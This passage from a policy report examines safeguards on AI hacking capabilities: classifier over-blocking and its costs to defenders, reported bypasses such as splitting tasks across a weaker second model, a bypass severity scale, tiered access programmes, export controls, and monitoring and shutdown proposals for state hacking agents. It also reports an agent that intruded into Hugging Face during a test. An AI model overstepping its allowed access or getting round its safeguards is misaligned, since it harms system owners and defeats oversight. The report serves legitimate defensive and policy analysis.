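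Fewer blocks are an improvement only if the safeguards still stop attackers. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as strong as before. For Fable 5.1, it gave some evidence from a test in which an automated attacker with 400 calls to the model found the safeguards about as hard to get around as Fable 5's. But some of the drop in blocks from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 presumably came from allowing vulnerability searches in source code, rather than from a more accurate classifier.

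### Measuring both kinds of error

As Campbell and colleagues point out, safety tests usually count only the harmful requests that a model fulfils. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Also counting the legitimate requests that a model refuses makes it possible to compare safeguards fairly, but most of the public evidence comes from the companies that sell the models.

Anthropic's test of trained refusals is one of the few to report both the share of malicious requests stopped and the share of legitimate requests the model failed to help with. At those rates, a provider with the illustrative million requests would stop 903 of the 1,000 malicious ones and fail to help with about 16,000 legitimate ones. This calculation assumes that real requests are as easy to classify as the 122 in the test, but attackers have reason to make theirs harder.

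Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1's classifiers for both errors, using separate sets of conversations. The classifiers flagged nearly all the harmful examples. On defensive coding, they blocked much less than Fable 5's classifiers but more than those of Opus 5, which has weaker hacking abilities and a smaller safety margin. An AI system labelled which coding sessions were purely defensive, so that result depends partly on the accuracy of its labels. The classifiers may also catch a smaller share of real attacks than of test examples, because attackers can adapt their requests after a block.

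Researchers disagree about what a safeguard should base its decisions on. Campbell and colleagues want models to consider the user's intent and authority. They suspect that models treat statements of permission as suspicious because attackers often lie about being security researchers. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) would ignore the stated purpose because of such lies. In one example from their paper, *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, three leading models refused a request that began with a malicious explanation but complied when the introduction was changed. A safeguard that relies on the stated purpose mainly stops attackers who admit what they are doing.

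Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI security company Irregular, propose to judge each request by five properties:

- how much of an attack the answer would complete
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the answer would replace
- how much it would help a defender
- how often legitimate users ask for such a thing

By this standard, a model that checks private code for common flaws contributes little to an attack. It contributes much more if it also writes a working exploit, and it completes most of the attack if it then finds targets and runs the exploit against them. Under the framework, each company decides how much risk to accept.

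Judging requests by their content would probably have spared many of the students, since hardening a system helps defenders a lot and attackers very little. But it cannot distinguish a penetration tester from an attacker, because their requests have the same content. To tell them apart, the provider needs to know who the user is and whether the system's owner has agreed to the test, and users cannot prove either just by typing a statement into the conversation.

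### Attacks in harmless-looking pieces

Every check on a single request is also vulnerable to attackers who divide a harmful task into parts that each look like ordinary programming or education. Linder and colleagues cite the GTG-1002 campaign, in which individually minor requests added up to a serious attack. Under their own framework, each of those requests would count as a small contribution, which is why they say that companies must also look at how requests combine.

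A provider could also try to block the parts, but software developers send huge numbers of similar requests every day, so blocking them would greatly increase false positives for very little gain. It makes more sense to connect the requests after they arrive, which is one purpose of Anthropic's 30-day records. This works best when the attacker uses one account. If the attacker spreads the parts across several accounts, the provider first has to discover that they belong together.

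Attackers are harder to stop when they split a task across several models. In some sessions with Fable 5.1, outside testers got a working exploit by dividing up the task, always with help from a second, weaker model. Anthropic expects weaker models could have achieved comparable results alone. Either way, a provider sees only the requests that reach its own service, not what an attacker does with another company's model or with an open-weight model on a private computer.

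Safeguards still slow such an attacker down. The testers had to do much of the work by hand, and their methods worked only for particular tasks. A person who must plan the attack, disguise each part and reassemble the results loses much of the benefit of an agent that can plan for itself. That loss will matter less as open-weight models become good enough to do the planning.

### How serious is a bypass?

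Anthropic expects people to keep finding ways around its safeguards, so it also needs a way to decide which bypasses matter. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a bypass that led Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write a demonstration exploit. The US government responded with its export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But when Anthropic tested less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, those models found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also produce the exploit.

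Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported bypass technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The fix therefore made work harder for defenders, even though, according to Anthropic, the bypass had given attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere.

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has since drafted a common scale for the severity of a bypass. Anthropic describes four criteria:

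| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up the work even of experts |
| Breadth: how many different offensive tasks it works for | It works for a single vulnerability | It works for many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation: how much effort it takes to turn the bypass into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
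| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted researcher is keeping it secret | It is already public |

The four scores add up to a provisional level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. If the capability gain is zero, the bypass stays at level 0 regardless of the other criteria. Reviewers may raise the provisional level, for example if a narrow bypass reveals a critical unknown flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it.

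Under these rules, the bypass that Amazon reported would probably score at or near zero. A universal bypass, which unlocks a whole class of harmful tasks, would score high on breadth. Anthropic says outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one before Fable 5's release and found none, although AISI made some progress towards one in a short test.

A bypass's score depends on what else attackers can use at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in a common logging program that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model find the flaw just before then would have been severe. Today it would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. Similarly, by December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Fable 5's underlying model on several simulated intrusions, so a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards that unlocked only those abilities would have been much less serious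 than in June. The blocks on those abilities also prevent less harm than they did, but they interrupt defenders as often as before.

This moving baseline gives companies a reason to relax safeguards as open-weight models catch up, but it also makes the scores disputable. They depend on tests of whether other models can do the same, and a developer whose product could be suspended has an interest in finding that they can. If governments are to rely on the scale, an independent body such as AISI would need to check the claimed capability gain.

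## Who should be given the most capable agents?

Differential access depends on knowing who is asking, because a penetration tester and a criminal can send a model identical requests. The provider must also decide which defenders get access and how capable a model they can use.

### Three approaches

Policy researchers distinguish three approaches, from the most open to the most closed:

| Approach | Suitable for | Who gets in | Main drawback |
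|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Abilities that add little to what attackers already have | Everyone, often with subsidies or training for the defenders who matter most | Little oversight, and attackers get in too |
| Manage access | Abilities that would help both sides considerably | Defenders who pass checks, usually in tiers | Slow and costly to run; favours organisations with staff to handle the application |
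| Deny by default | Abilities that would give a small group the power of a state agency | A few selected defenders, under close monitoring | Everyone else is exposed if an attacker builds or steals a similar model |

Even a deny-by-default policy gives some defenders access to the most capable agents. A model that finds flaws faster than anyone can report them is dangerous to release publicly, but software makers could use it to fix flaws in their products before shipping them.

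The choice depends first on how capable the model is. The developer tests it in several areas and goes by the highest score, since attackers would use the model for whatever it does best. The developer also has to allow for scaffolds that customers add, which can cheaply raise a model's abilities. Safeguards such as Fable 5's lower those abilities. If an open-weight model can already do as much, restriction achieves little and promoting access is usually better. By that standard, there is now little reason to withhold the multi-step intrusion skills that Kimi K3.1 Pro has, but there may still be good reason to withhold the ability to write difficult exploits.

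Access depends on two properties of the defender, security maturity and importance. Security maturity is the ability to use the model well and to stop others from stealing access to it. Importance is how much harm would follow if the defender's systems or software failed. An organisation that scores high on both, such as the maker of a widely used operating system, should get the strongest models first. Important organisations with weak security are difficult cases because they have a lot to gain from help, but an attacker could easily steal their access.

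### The two main programmes

Anthropic's Project Glasswing began with an access policy close to deny by default. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted it with OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, a managed programme that was adding tiers for anyone willing to pass stricter checks. OpenAI now calls that programme Daybreak, with a Blue tier for most defenders and a stricter Red tier.

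| | Project Glasswing | Trusted Access for Cyber (Daybreak) |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted | About 50 organisations in April 2026 and about 150 more in June | Thousands of defenders in 2,000 organisations and workspaces by September 2026 |
| Selection | Anthropic looks for partners whose code, if attacked, could cause a catastrophe | Individuals, companies and governments apply, and OpenAI reviews each request |
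| Checks | Security requirements that Anthropic did not list when it expanded the programme | Identity verification, legal attestations, secure login and monitoring |
| Permitted uses | Defensive work, such as scanning code, writing patches and penetration testing | Defensive work on systems that the user owns, operates or has explicit permission to test |
| Grounds for removal | Not stated in the June announcement | Detected abuse; OpenAI can also reduce quotas or move a user to a lower tier |

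The numbers admitted are not strictly comparable. OpenAI's total, from *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), counts organisations and workspaces together and does not separate Blue from Red. Most of the 2,000 may have much less access than a Glasswing partner.

Anthropic selects partners for their importance. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. Selecting this way gives a lot of protection per partner, because fixing a flaw in widely used software protects people who never use the model. But Anthropic also expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber abilities, and its 200 or so partners are at most 0.2 percent of that number. Anthropic is moving towards managed access with the three tiers outlined at the start, which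 it opened to applicants in October.

OpenAI started with a wider group and has become stricter about who can use its most capable models. In its February pilot, individuals could verify their identity to avoid some blocks, and a limited set of organisations could use more permissive models. Its first model made for security work, GPT-5.4-Cyber, followed in April. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes it as a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security tasks and can examine compiled programs. Its successors were GPT-5.5-Cyber in May, GPT-5.6-Cyber in August and GPT-6 Cyber in November.

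A model can be more permissive without being more capable. OpenAI expected GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more willing to help with hacking than the ordinary GPT-5.5, but not much better at it. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the difference with a known flaw in web software. GPT-5.5 refused to write a demonstration exploit for an unapproved user. It wrote one for an approved user but refused to try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber also agreed to the live test.

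In August, OpenAI measured how often its models complete requests for advanced work, such as building exploit chains (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of requests from ordinary users and 2.0 percent from Blue users, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red users can reach, completed 95 percent. Passing the Blue checks therefore makes almost no difference for this kind of work. The test counts only whether the model helped, so a model that helped every attacker would score 100 percent. With GPT-5.6-Cyber, preventing misuse depends much more on choosing the right users and monitoring what they do.

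Under OpenAI's current rules, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and a few other models, but not on the best general models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that solved AISI's hardest cyber range, keep their standard safeguards unless the user's organisation has approval for Red. GPT-6 Cyber requires both Red and a further approval.

### What the checks can prove

An identity check establishes who a user is, which conversation alone cannot do, so users with verified accounts don't have to persuade the model of their identity.

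Verification proves less about a person's intentions than about their identity. A state could apply through a real company, and an honest employee could go beyond what a client permitted. OpenAI covers these cases with legal attestations, in which users promise to follow the rules. These promises mostly deter people who have a business or career to lose.

Much of the checking is therefore meant to keep strangers out of approved accounts. Since September, every individual account in Daybreak has needed a hardware security key, a small device the user must have to log in, so a stolen password is not enough. In May, OpenAI let organisations confirm instead that their own login system resists phishing (tricking people into giving away their passwords). GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from internet addresses that the organisation has registered. Reduced refusals are off by default, and an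 administrator has to enable them for particular employees or projects. This limits what an intruder gets by breaking into a random account at an approved company.

Even approved users are blocked from some activities. In May, these included stealing credentials, hiding in a network, deploying malware and exploiting other people's systems. When OpenAI sees more risk, it can require a new login, cut a user's quota or remove access, according to its *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026). The plan does not give a threshold for any of these steps, so a security team can't be sure in advance what would make it lose access during an incident.

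Monitoring also has drawbacks for defenders. A vulnerability researcher's sessions can contain details of unpatched flaws, and a consultant's can contain a client's secrets. In late October, OpenAI told Blue users with personal accounts that it would use their session data to improve its models, even if they had opted out. Some feared that OpenAI would use their work to compete with them. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company then clarified that users could still opt out of training and that it wanted the data to prevent abuse. Defenders who cannot accept data collection even for that purpose may choose an unmonitored open-weight model.

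Vetting users also doesn't ensure that the agent will behave safely. The July intrusion into Hugging Face began in a test of OpenAI's own models and involved no customer misuse. OpenAI has since trained GPT-6 Cyber on a simulation of that incident to teach it which systems it may access. The company also advises customers to run such agents in isolated environments and to have risky actions reviewed before they take effect. Without these precautions, an honest but careless customer could cause the kind of break-in that the identity check was meant to prevent.

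### A bank, a water utility and a volunteer

A large bank is the easiest of the three cases. It has a security team, writes much of its own software and can restrict the model to a few employees. Its failure would harm millions of customers. Managed access at the highest tier suits it well. Only the team that rehearses attacks would use a model that builds exploits, and ordinary staff would use a lower tier. Both programmes have admitted banks. Eight of the 17 companies on OpenAI's first published list of participants, *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), were financial firms, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America. The main danger is that a bank is a valuable target, and an intruder already inside its network might also find the model.

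A small water utility matters a great deal to the town it serves, but it may have no security specialist. A model that writes exploits would then be of little use, because nobody there could judge the results and the utility might be unable to patch the equipment anyway. Its account would also be easier to steal than a bank's. The utility needs somebody else to operate the model on its behalf, and simple tools and training for its own staff.

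OpenAI is trying something like this with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports American state and local bodies. The pilot gives public-sector and water-system defenders access to Daybreak, training and hands-on help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how many will take part. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI had already offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free use and technical assistance. Teams reportedly used this support to develop and confirm fixes while the water kept running.

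The volunteer maintainer is harder to classify. Their code may be inside thousands of products, so it can be as important as the bank, but the "organisation" is one person. Individuals can apply for Blue, which is enough to review code and test patches, but not for Red. This restriction is probably acceptable for most maintainers, who need to know whether a reported flaw is real and how to fix it, but rarely need to break into a live system.

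Judging by the Glasswing backlog, volunteer maintainers seem to lack time most, and access to a capable model does not give them more of it. OpenAI offers selected maintainers credits meant to reduce their workload and its Codex Security tool, which checks findings in an isolated environment and proposes patches. By April its open-source programme had provided free scanning to more than 1,000 projects. A few verified reports with tested patches help a volunteer with two free evenings a week more than permission to use a model that finds hundreds of new flaws.

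### How wide should the circle be?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both argued that defenders need these models before attackers get them, but in April they disagreed about how many defenders to trust. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for wide release. OpenAI replied that criminals would use whatever was available and did not need the best model to do harm, so limiting defensive access to a handful of approved partners would not address the main problem. It also doubted that it was "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

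The case for a small circle is that every additional partner is another place from which access can leak. If each of n partners independently has a chance q of losing control of its access in a given year, then:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The risks in this table are illustrative:

| Partners | Risk of 1% each | Risk of 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |
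| 2,000 | Nearly 100% | 86% |

A small group of partners is safer, but if each has a 1 percent risk of a leak, even 50 partners leave a large chance of at least one. The overall chance is almost the same for 200 partners at 1 percent as for 2,000 at 0.1 percent, so making each partner ten times as secure offsets making the group ten times as large. This is a good argument for hardware keys and registered addresses. The formula understates one risk, because partners share suppliers and one break-in at a supplier could expose many of them at once.

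Neither programme has to give partners the weights, so admitting more partners mainly creates more temporary leaks, which end when the provider closes the stolen account. If each of 2,000 accounts had a 1 percent chance of being stolen in a year, about 20 would be stolen annually. Attackers would get about 20 weeks of use in total if the provider noticed each theft within a week, and about 260 weeks if it took three months.

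The benefits of giving more organizations access depend on the task. A few dozen companies write much of the most widely shared software, so giving them access first captures much of the benefit of finding flaws. But these companies cannot check how a hospital has set up its network or make it install an update. Most attacks exploit known flaws, so that local work needs help from models too, though it seldom requires writing new exploits. It therefore makes sense to give a small group access to models for exploit development and a much larger group access to models for reviewing code, investigating incidents and patching.

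In practice, the companies' approaches have become more similar. Anthropic has opened its tiers to applicants, while OpenAI at first offered GPT-6 Cyber to only a limited number of Red customers. TechInformed had noted in the spring that leading developers were converging on restricted distribution. The remaining dispute is mostly about how quickly each ability should be extended from the smaller group of users to the larger one.

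### Who is left out

Independent researchers now have fewer ways to get the highest level of access. In August, OpenAI described both Blue and Red as available to approved individuals. Its current rules reserve Red for businesses, with some exceptions that nobody can apply for. Independent researchers often examine products without the manufacturer's invitation, and the requirement to own a system or have explicit permission to test it leaves them unsure how much of that work is allowed. Anthropic's importance criterion does not favour them either, since a lone researcher usually has no codebase that 100 million people depend on.

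The same criterion disadvantages small countries. An attack that shut down the whole electricity grid in a country of ten million people would be a national disaster, but it would directly affect only a tenth of the 100 million people Anthropic cites for most partners. Anthropic does not treat that figure as a strict minimum, and the partners it added in June come from more than 15 countries, but most of the world still has no known partner. Hale (2026) reports in *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* that BT, which joined in June, was the first British company to do so publicly. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reports that a small number of Indian organisations got access, but does not name them.

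OpenAI's largest subsidy also goes to American defenders first. In September the company committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, and aimed to have defenders use it within six months. It gave priority to American operators of essential services, local governments, smaller banks and open-source maintainers, and planned to extend the offer to partner countries afterwards. A week later OpenAI announced that it would approve every verified government body for Blue at half the commercial price, though Red still costs the full price. Even with a discount, foreign defenders can lose access overnight if the government of the provider's country orders it, as the American order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed in June.

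Money and approval may not be enough for the smallest operators, because they also need someone who can fill in the application, set up the accounts and understand the results. OpenAI acknowledges in its plan that many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities cannot run such models themselves. It proposes to reach them through security vendors and managed service providers (companies that run other organisations' computer systems for a fee).

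### Partners as a way in

Intermediaries help small operators but concentrate risk. A managed service provider can typically reach the systems of many clients. If it also has a model that finds and exploits flaws, an intruder who takes over the provider could get the model, the provider's connections to its clients' networks and perhaps a list of the clients' unfixed weaknesses.

Attackers already target the tools such companies use. TechInformed cites a 2026 report by the security company Guardz in which abuse of remote management software accounted for 26 percent of detections, making it the largest threat to customers' computers. Technicians use this software to control clients' machines remotely. The figure does not concern AI models, and Guardz sells protection to these same providers, but it shows that criminals see the value of trusted access to clients' machines.

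The illegal resellers that the NCSC mentioned in November show that there is also a market for access to models. This is only indirect evidence about restricted models, which have fewer accounts and stricter logins, but it suggests that thieves could easily sell a stolen Red or Glasswing account, and for more than an ordinary one.

OpenAI tries to reduce this risk by forbidding approved users to resell or share access, or to build it into products for their own customers. This ban is easy to enforce against a company that openly advertises the service, but much harder to enforce against an employee who quietly passes along a friend's requests, because the provider sees a verified account, a registered address and plausible security work. In April, OpenAI had even less visibility when customers used its models through another company's platform, and it warned that it might limit access to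 the permissive models there. A provider that relies on intermediaries should probably require them to record which client each request was for, so that the provider can check a sample of requests against the clients' written permission.

### Between full access and none

The first of several middle options is a supervised service. In August, OpenAI expanded a programme in which approved security companies and consultancies, including Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike, use its cyber models on behalf of their customers. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), only the partner has access to the models. The partner and customer agree in advance which systems the partner may test, and the partner reviews the findings before anyone acts on them.

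For the most dangerous models, a developer or government could let nobody else operate the model. Its own specialists would use the model to attack a client's network on request, as a state agency might, and report the weaknesses. This would keep the number of accounts very small, but the specialists could serve only a limited number of clients. Hospitals would have to compete with banks for places, and a service that charged market prices would mostly serve the banks.

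A finished tool can reach many more people than a team of specialists can. The user submits code and gets back a proposed patch, while the provider decides what the model may do in between. Codex Security and Anthropic's Claude Security both work roughly like this. A stricter design would build an exploit inside the provider's isolated environment, use it to test the patch, and then delete it. The user would see only the patch and the test result. An attacker could still submit somebody else's code and work backwards from the patch to the flaw, so the tool would slow a skilled attacker less than an unskilled one. Defenders who doubted a finding would also be unable to examine the evidence.

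Limiting the model to software the user owns would deal with that attacker directly, if the provider could check ownership. OpenAI's rule on authorised systems currently depends largely on the user's word. The provider could confirm that an applicant controls a website by asking them to publish a code on it. For an open-source project, it could check that the applicant has the right to publish new versions. That test would suit the volunteer maintainer particularly well, since it requires no employer or security department. Ownership checks would be less useful to the water utility, because the code in its equipment belongs to a manufacturer. The utility can prove that it owns the pumps, but it would still need the manufacturer to look for the flaw and release the patch.

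## What can export rules and agreements between states achieve?

Governments were restricting the sale of hacking tools long before AI agents existed. They usually do this through export licences, which require a company to get its own government's permission before sending a listed product abroad. States first agreed to require licences for hacking software in 2013, but they worded the rules so broadly that they covered much ordinary defensive work.

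### The 2013 control on "intrusion software"

During the Arab Spring, the public learned that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with software from Western companies. Britain and France raised the problem in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree on common export lists for weapons and for goods with both civilian and military uses. It now has 42 members, including the United States, Russia and almost all of the European Union, but not China. The group cannot bind its members, who apply the lists through their own laws (Hinck, 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*).

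In December 2013 the members agreed on a definition of "intrusion software". It covers programs built or altered "to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat protective countermeasures". Monitoring tools include antivirus products, and protective countermeasures include sandboxing, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer. To meet the definition, the software must also either extract data or change how a program normally runs so that the program carries out instructions from outside.

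The members controlled products specially designed to create, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology required to develop such software, but not the software itself. The control on products fitted the surveillance kits that companies such as Hacking Team sold to police and intelligence agencies, but the control on technology covered much more. Many exploits meet the definition of intrusion software, so a researcher who works out how to exploit a flaw, even just to prove that it is real, produces controlled technology. Just Security warned that governments would struggle to write rules that covered spyware such as FinFisher without also covering information about vulnerabilities or programs that update themselves.

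### The American draft and its critics

In May 2015 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to put the control into American law. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), its draft, would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. It explicitly covered penetration-testing products and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". Officials would normally have refused a licence for anything with zero-day exploit capabilities, so the draft was strictest on work with unknown flaws, which software makers most need to hear about.

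The draft also covered deemed exports. Export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as sending it abroad, so an American researcher could have needed a licence to show an exploit to a foreign colleague in the same office.

The government received almost 300 comments. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, called the wording overbroad and vague and expected it to affect academic research directly. According to Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States*, companies complained that the wording also covered self-updating antivirus programs and tools that detect attacks on office computers. Such products often alter how other programs run, as intrusion software does. Officials published 32 answers to common questions, and these answers drew further objections.

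These objections were predictions, since the draft never took effect, and many of the companies had products to sell. But even Privacy International, which campaigns against government surveillance, found in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) that the draft lacked clear protection for security research. The Bureau acknowledged that it did not know what the impact would be.

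### The exemptions

The Commerce Department abandoned the draft and in March 2016 promised to seek the removal of the controls. Changing a Wassenaar list takes consensus, and that December the American delegation failed to persuade the other 40 members. A year later they agreed to three changes:

- The control on software now covers products designed for "command and control" of intrusion software, instead of anything designed to operate or communicate with it.
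- Technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident is exempt.
- Software that only provides basic updates is exempt.

Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who advised the American delegation, told CyberScoop that people who disclose vulnerabilities and respond to incidents would no longer have to worry about licences when sharing their tools abroad. The exemption is somewhat narrower than that, because it covers technology, which export law treats separately from finished software.

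The United States added the new text to its own rules in October 2021. It also added an exception that lets companies export the controlled items to most countries without applying for a licence (Federal Register, 2021). The exception does not cover embargoed countries, many foreign governments, or most private buyers in countries that raise security concerns. Exporters also lose the exception if they have reason to know that someone will use the item on a computer system without the system owner's permission.

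| Defensive act | 2015 draft | 2021 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Selling a penetration-testing product to a foreign company | Licence for every country except Canada | No licence for most countries |
| Telling a foreign software maker how to exploit an unpublished flaw in its product | Licence probably needed | Exempt as vulnerability disclosure |
| Sending a foreign security team technical details of an attack in progress | Licence probably needed | Exempt as incident response |
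| Showing unpublished exploit research to a foreign colleague in the United States | Licence potentially needed | Usually no licence, unless the colleague represents a restricted government or comes from an embargoed country |
| Distributing a program that installs basic updates | Companies feared that it needed a licence | Exempt |

The rule still requires exporters to investigate their customers, which will be much easier for a large company with a legal department than for an independent researcher. The law firm DLA Piper judged in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) that the exception depends so heavily on the facts of each sale that it is useful only for a narrow subset of exports, but the Bureau expected the whole rule to have minimal impact.

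The rule took effect on 7 March 2022 (Mohawk Global, *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March*, 2022), more than eight years after the original agreement. Open-weight models have recently taken four to seven months to match the best closed models at hacking, so a control on a particular AI capability that took as long to adopt would be obsolete long before it took effect.

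### Did sellers of hacking tools notice?

There is little evidence that the controls reduced sales to abusive governments. The European Union put intrusion software on its export control list in 2015, but Hinck notes that reports of European companies selling surveillance kits to Middle Eastern dictators continued. The control may still have prevented some sales, because refused and abandoned sales rarely become public. It is also unclear how much the controls harm defenders in Europe. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) mentions criticism that these rules hinder international bug bounties and the sharing of vulnerabilities across borders, but does not measure the effect.

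Sellers can also export tools that the control lists don't cover. *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, cites reports of companies exporting digital forensics tools that needed no licence because they fell short of the listed technical standards. Governments can also reverse their policies. Israel, which applies the Wassenaar list but is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, tried to define intrusion software more strictly in early 2016, then substantially loosened its licensing requirements a few months later.

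Agents fit these controls even less well than spyware does. Mythos Preview became good at exploiting flaws through general improvements in coding and reasoning, so it would be hard to argue that anyone "specially designed" it for intrusion. A scaffold written for hacking fits better, but the American rule does not apply to software that its author has published for anyone to use. That would probably exempt scaffolds such as Artex, which was freely available on GitHub. The US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 through an order naming those models, without waiting for a new entry on an international list.

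Some governments also have catch-all controls, which let them require an export licence for a product that isn't on a control list. The European Union has one for tools designed for covert surveillance of people, if the buyer may use them for repression or serious human rights violations. It could apply to an agent built to spy on journalists, but probably not to one built for extortion.

Adding agents to the Wassenaar control list would require the consent of every member, including Russia. The European Commission (2025) blames Russia's behaviour since its attack on Ukraine for the difficulty of reaching agreement. EU members have responded by committing to control additional items anyway. A smaller group of states can act faster, but sellers outside the group remain free to export.

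### The Pall Mall Process

France and Britain started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to deal with commercial cyber intrusion capabilities. In April 2025 the group produced a code of practice for states. In a guide funded by the British foreign ministry, Bromley and Brockmann list 27 supporters, including the United States, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and Ghana. China, Russia, India and Israel are not on the list.

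The code covers how states develop, buy, transfer and use these tools. On exports, supporters commit to applying controls "where applicable", setting up national frameworks "to the extent possible" and exploring ways to update existing export lists. The code is voluntary, and each state decides how much to do. It does not define the tools it covers, but officials have said they mean spyware, hacking for hire, and the vulnerabilities and exploits that both depend on. An agent that a company rents out to break into systems would plausibly count as hacking for hire, but a state could disagree without breaking any rule.

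The code also adds few new exporters. Of its 27 supporters, 24 belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement and two more, Kosovo and Moldova, already use the EU's list, so Ghana is the only addition. The code therefore contributes to export control mainly by encouraging states to use powers they already have, for example by sharing and publishing their licensing decisions. Published refusals would provide some evidence about whether the controls affect sellers.

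### EternalBlue

Export rules do not help when a government builds a hacking tool for itself and then loses it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) did this with EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows file sharing. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it along with other NSA tools. WannaCry used it to spread in May, and NotPetya, an attack by Russia, did the same in June. Dubber and Lazar put the damage from the two at more than $14 billion. NotPetya also hit Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft.

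An intelligence agency that keeps an exploit secret can use it for spying, but everyone who runs the software stays vulnerable, including people in the agency's own country. Telling the software maker allows it to release a patch, which protects users who install it and makes the exploit less useful. Microsoft released a patch for EternalBlue in March 2017, a month before the leak. The worms still did so much damage because many organisations had not installed the patch.

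A leaked agent would be harder to deal with than a leaked exploit like EternalBlue, because once everyone had patched one flaw, the agent could look for another. Those who picked up EternalBlue also had to build a worm around it and choose what the worm would do, whereas an agent could do much of that work for them. Dubber and Lazar argue that someone could rebuild a military agent from its model weights alone, so even a partial leak would be dangerous. The thief would still need suitable hardware and a scaffold, but scaffolds are easy to get.

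Model weights are much larger than an exploit, so a government has some chance of noticing if they are stolen. Dubber and Lazar doubt that their size protects them reliably, since intruders have taken hundreds of gigabytes from companies such as AT&T without being detected in time.

An agency that stockpiles a cyber agent can run it on the software its own country depends on, report most of the flaws it finds, and still keep the agent, whereas it could not reveal an exploit such as EternalBlue and keep using it. Reporting flaws would close some of the agency's ways into foreign systems that run the same software, so it would probably hold back the most useful flaws.

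The harm from a leak also depends on how far ahead the agent is of what attackers can already download. If a state has only added a scaffold to a commercial model, open-weight models may catch up within months. An agent trained on classified exploits and records of past operations could stay ahead for longer. IAPS gives a possible timeline for the most autonomous agents, the HACCAs. At first, they would cost tens of millions of dollars, and only the United States and China could obtain them. One to three years later, states such as Iran and North Korea might have them, and after three to seven years, so might skilled individuals with a few thousand dollars. IAPS presents this timeline as an illustration, not a forecast, and a leak could shorten it.

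### Rules for a state's own agents

IAPS thinks a complete ban on HACCAs would probably fail, because governments want them for spying and for operations against illicit weapons programmes. It proposes conditions that states should meet before using one:

| Stage | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Development | Protect the weights at the two highest levels of a five-level security scale; build and test the agent in isolated networks; check training data for tampering |
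| Authorisation | Require approval from a president or minister for high-risk operations, with a written risk assessment and oversight by legislators |
| Operation | Have a second AI system monitor the agent; include a way to shut it down; keep people able to override any operation meant to destroy physical equipment |
| Afterwards | Report serious incidents and protect staff who raise concerns |

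Protecting model weights is the safeguard most directly relevant to limiting spread, and governments could require it in their contracts with AI companies. The shutdown mechanism is the hardest to build. An agent on a secret mission may avoid contacting its operators because its messages could expose it, and in that case nobody can monitor it continuously. The operators must still be able to stop the agent without giving the target the same ability. IAPS suggests either a hidden signal known only to the operator or a monitor that destroys the agent when it detects tampering. It acknowledges that many of its proposed safeguards are untested.

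Dubber and Lazar would add two limits on states. Governments should not steal and publish one another's hacking tools, since that is how criminals got the NSA's exploits. They also should not give capable agents to proxies, such as criminal gangs or volunteer hackers who act on a state's behalf. Both limits are in a government's interest, because leaked tools can be used against its own companies. However, proxies make an attack easier to deny, so some governments will be tempted to use them anyway.

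### Private firms as operators

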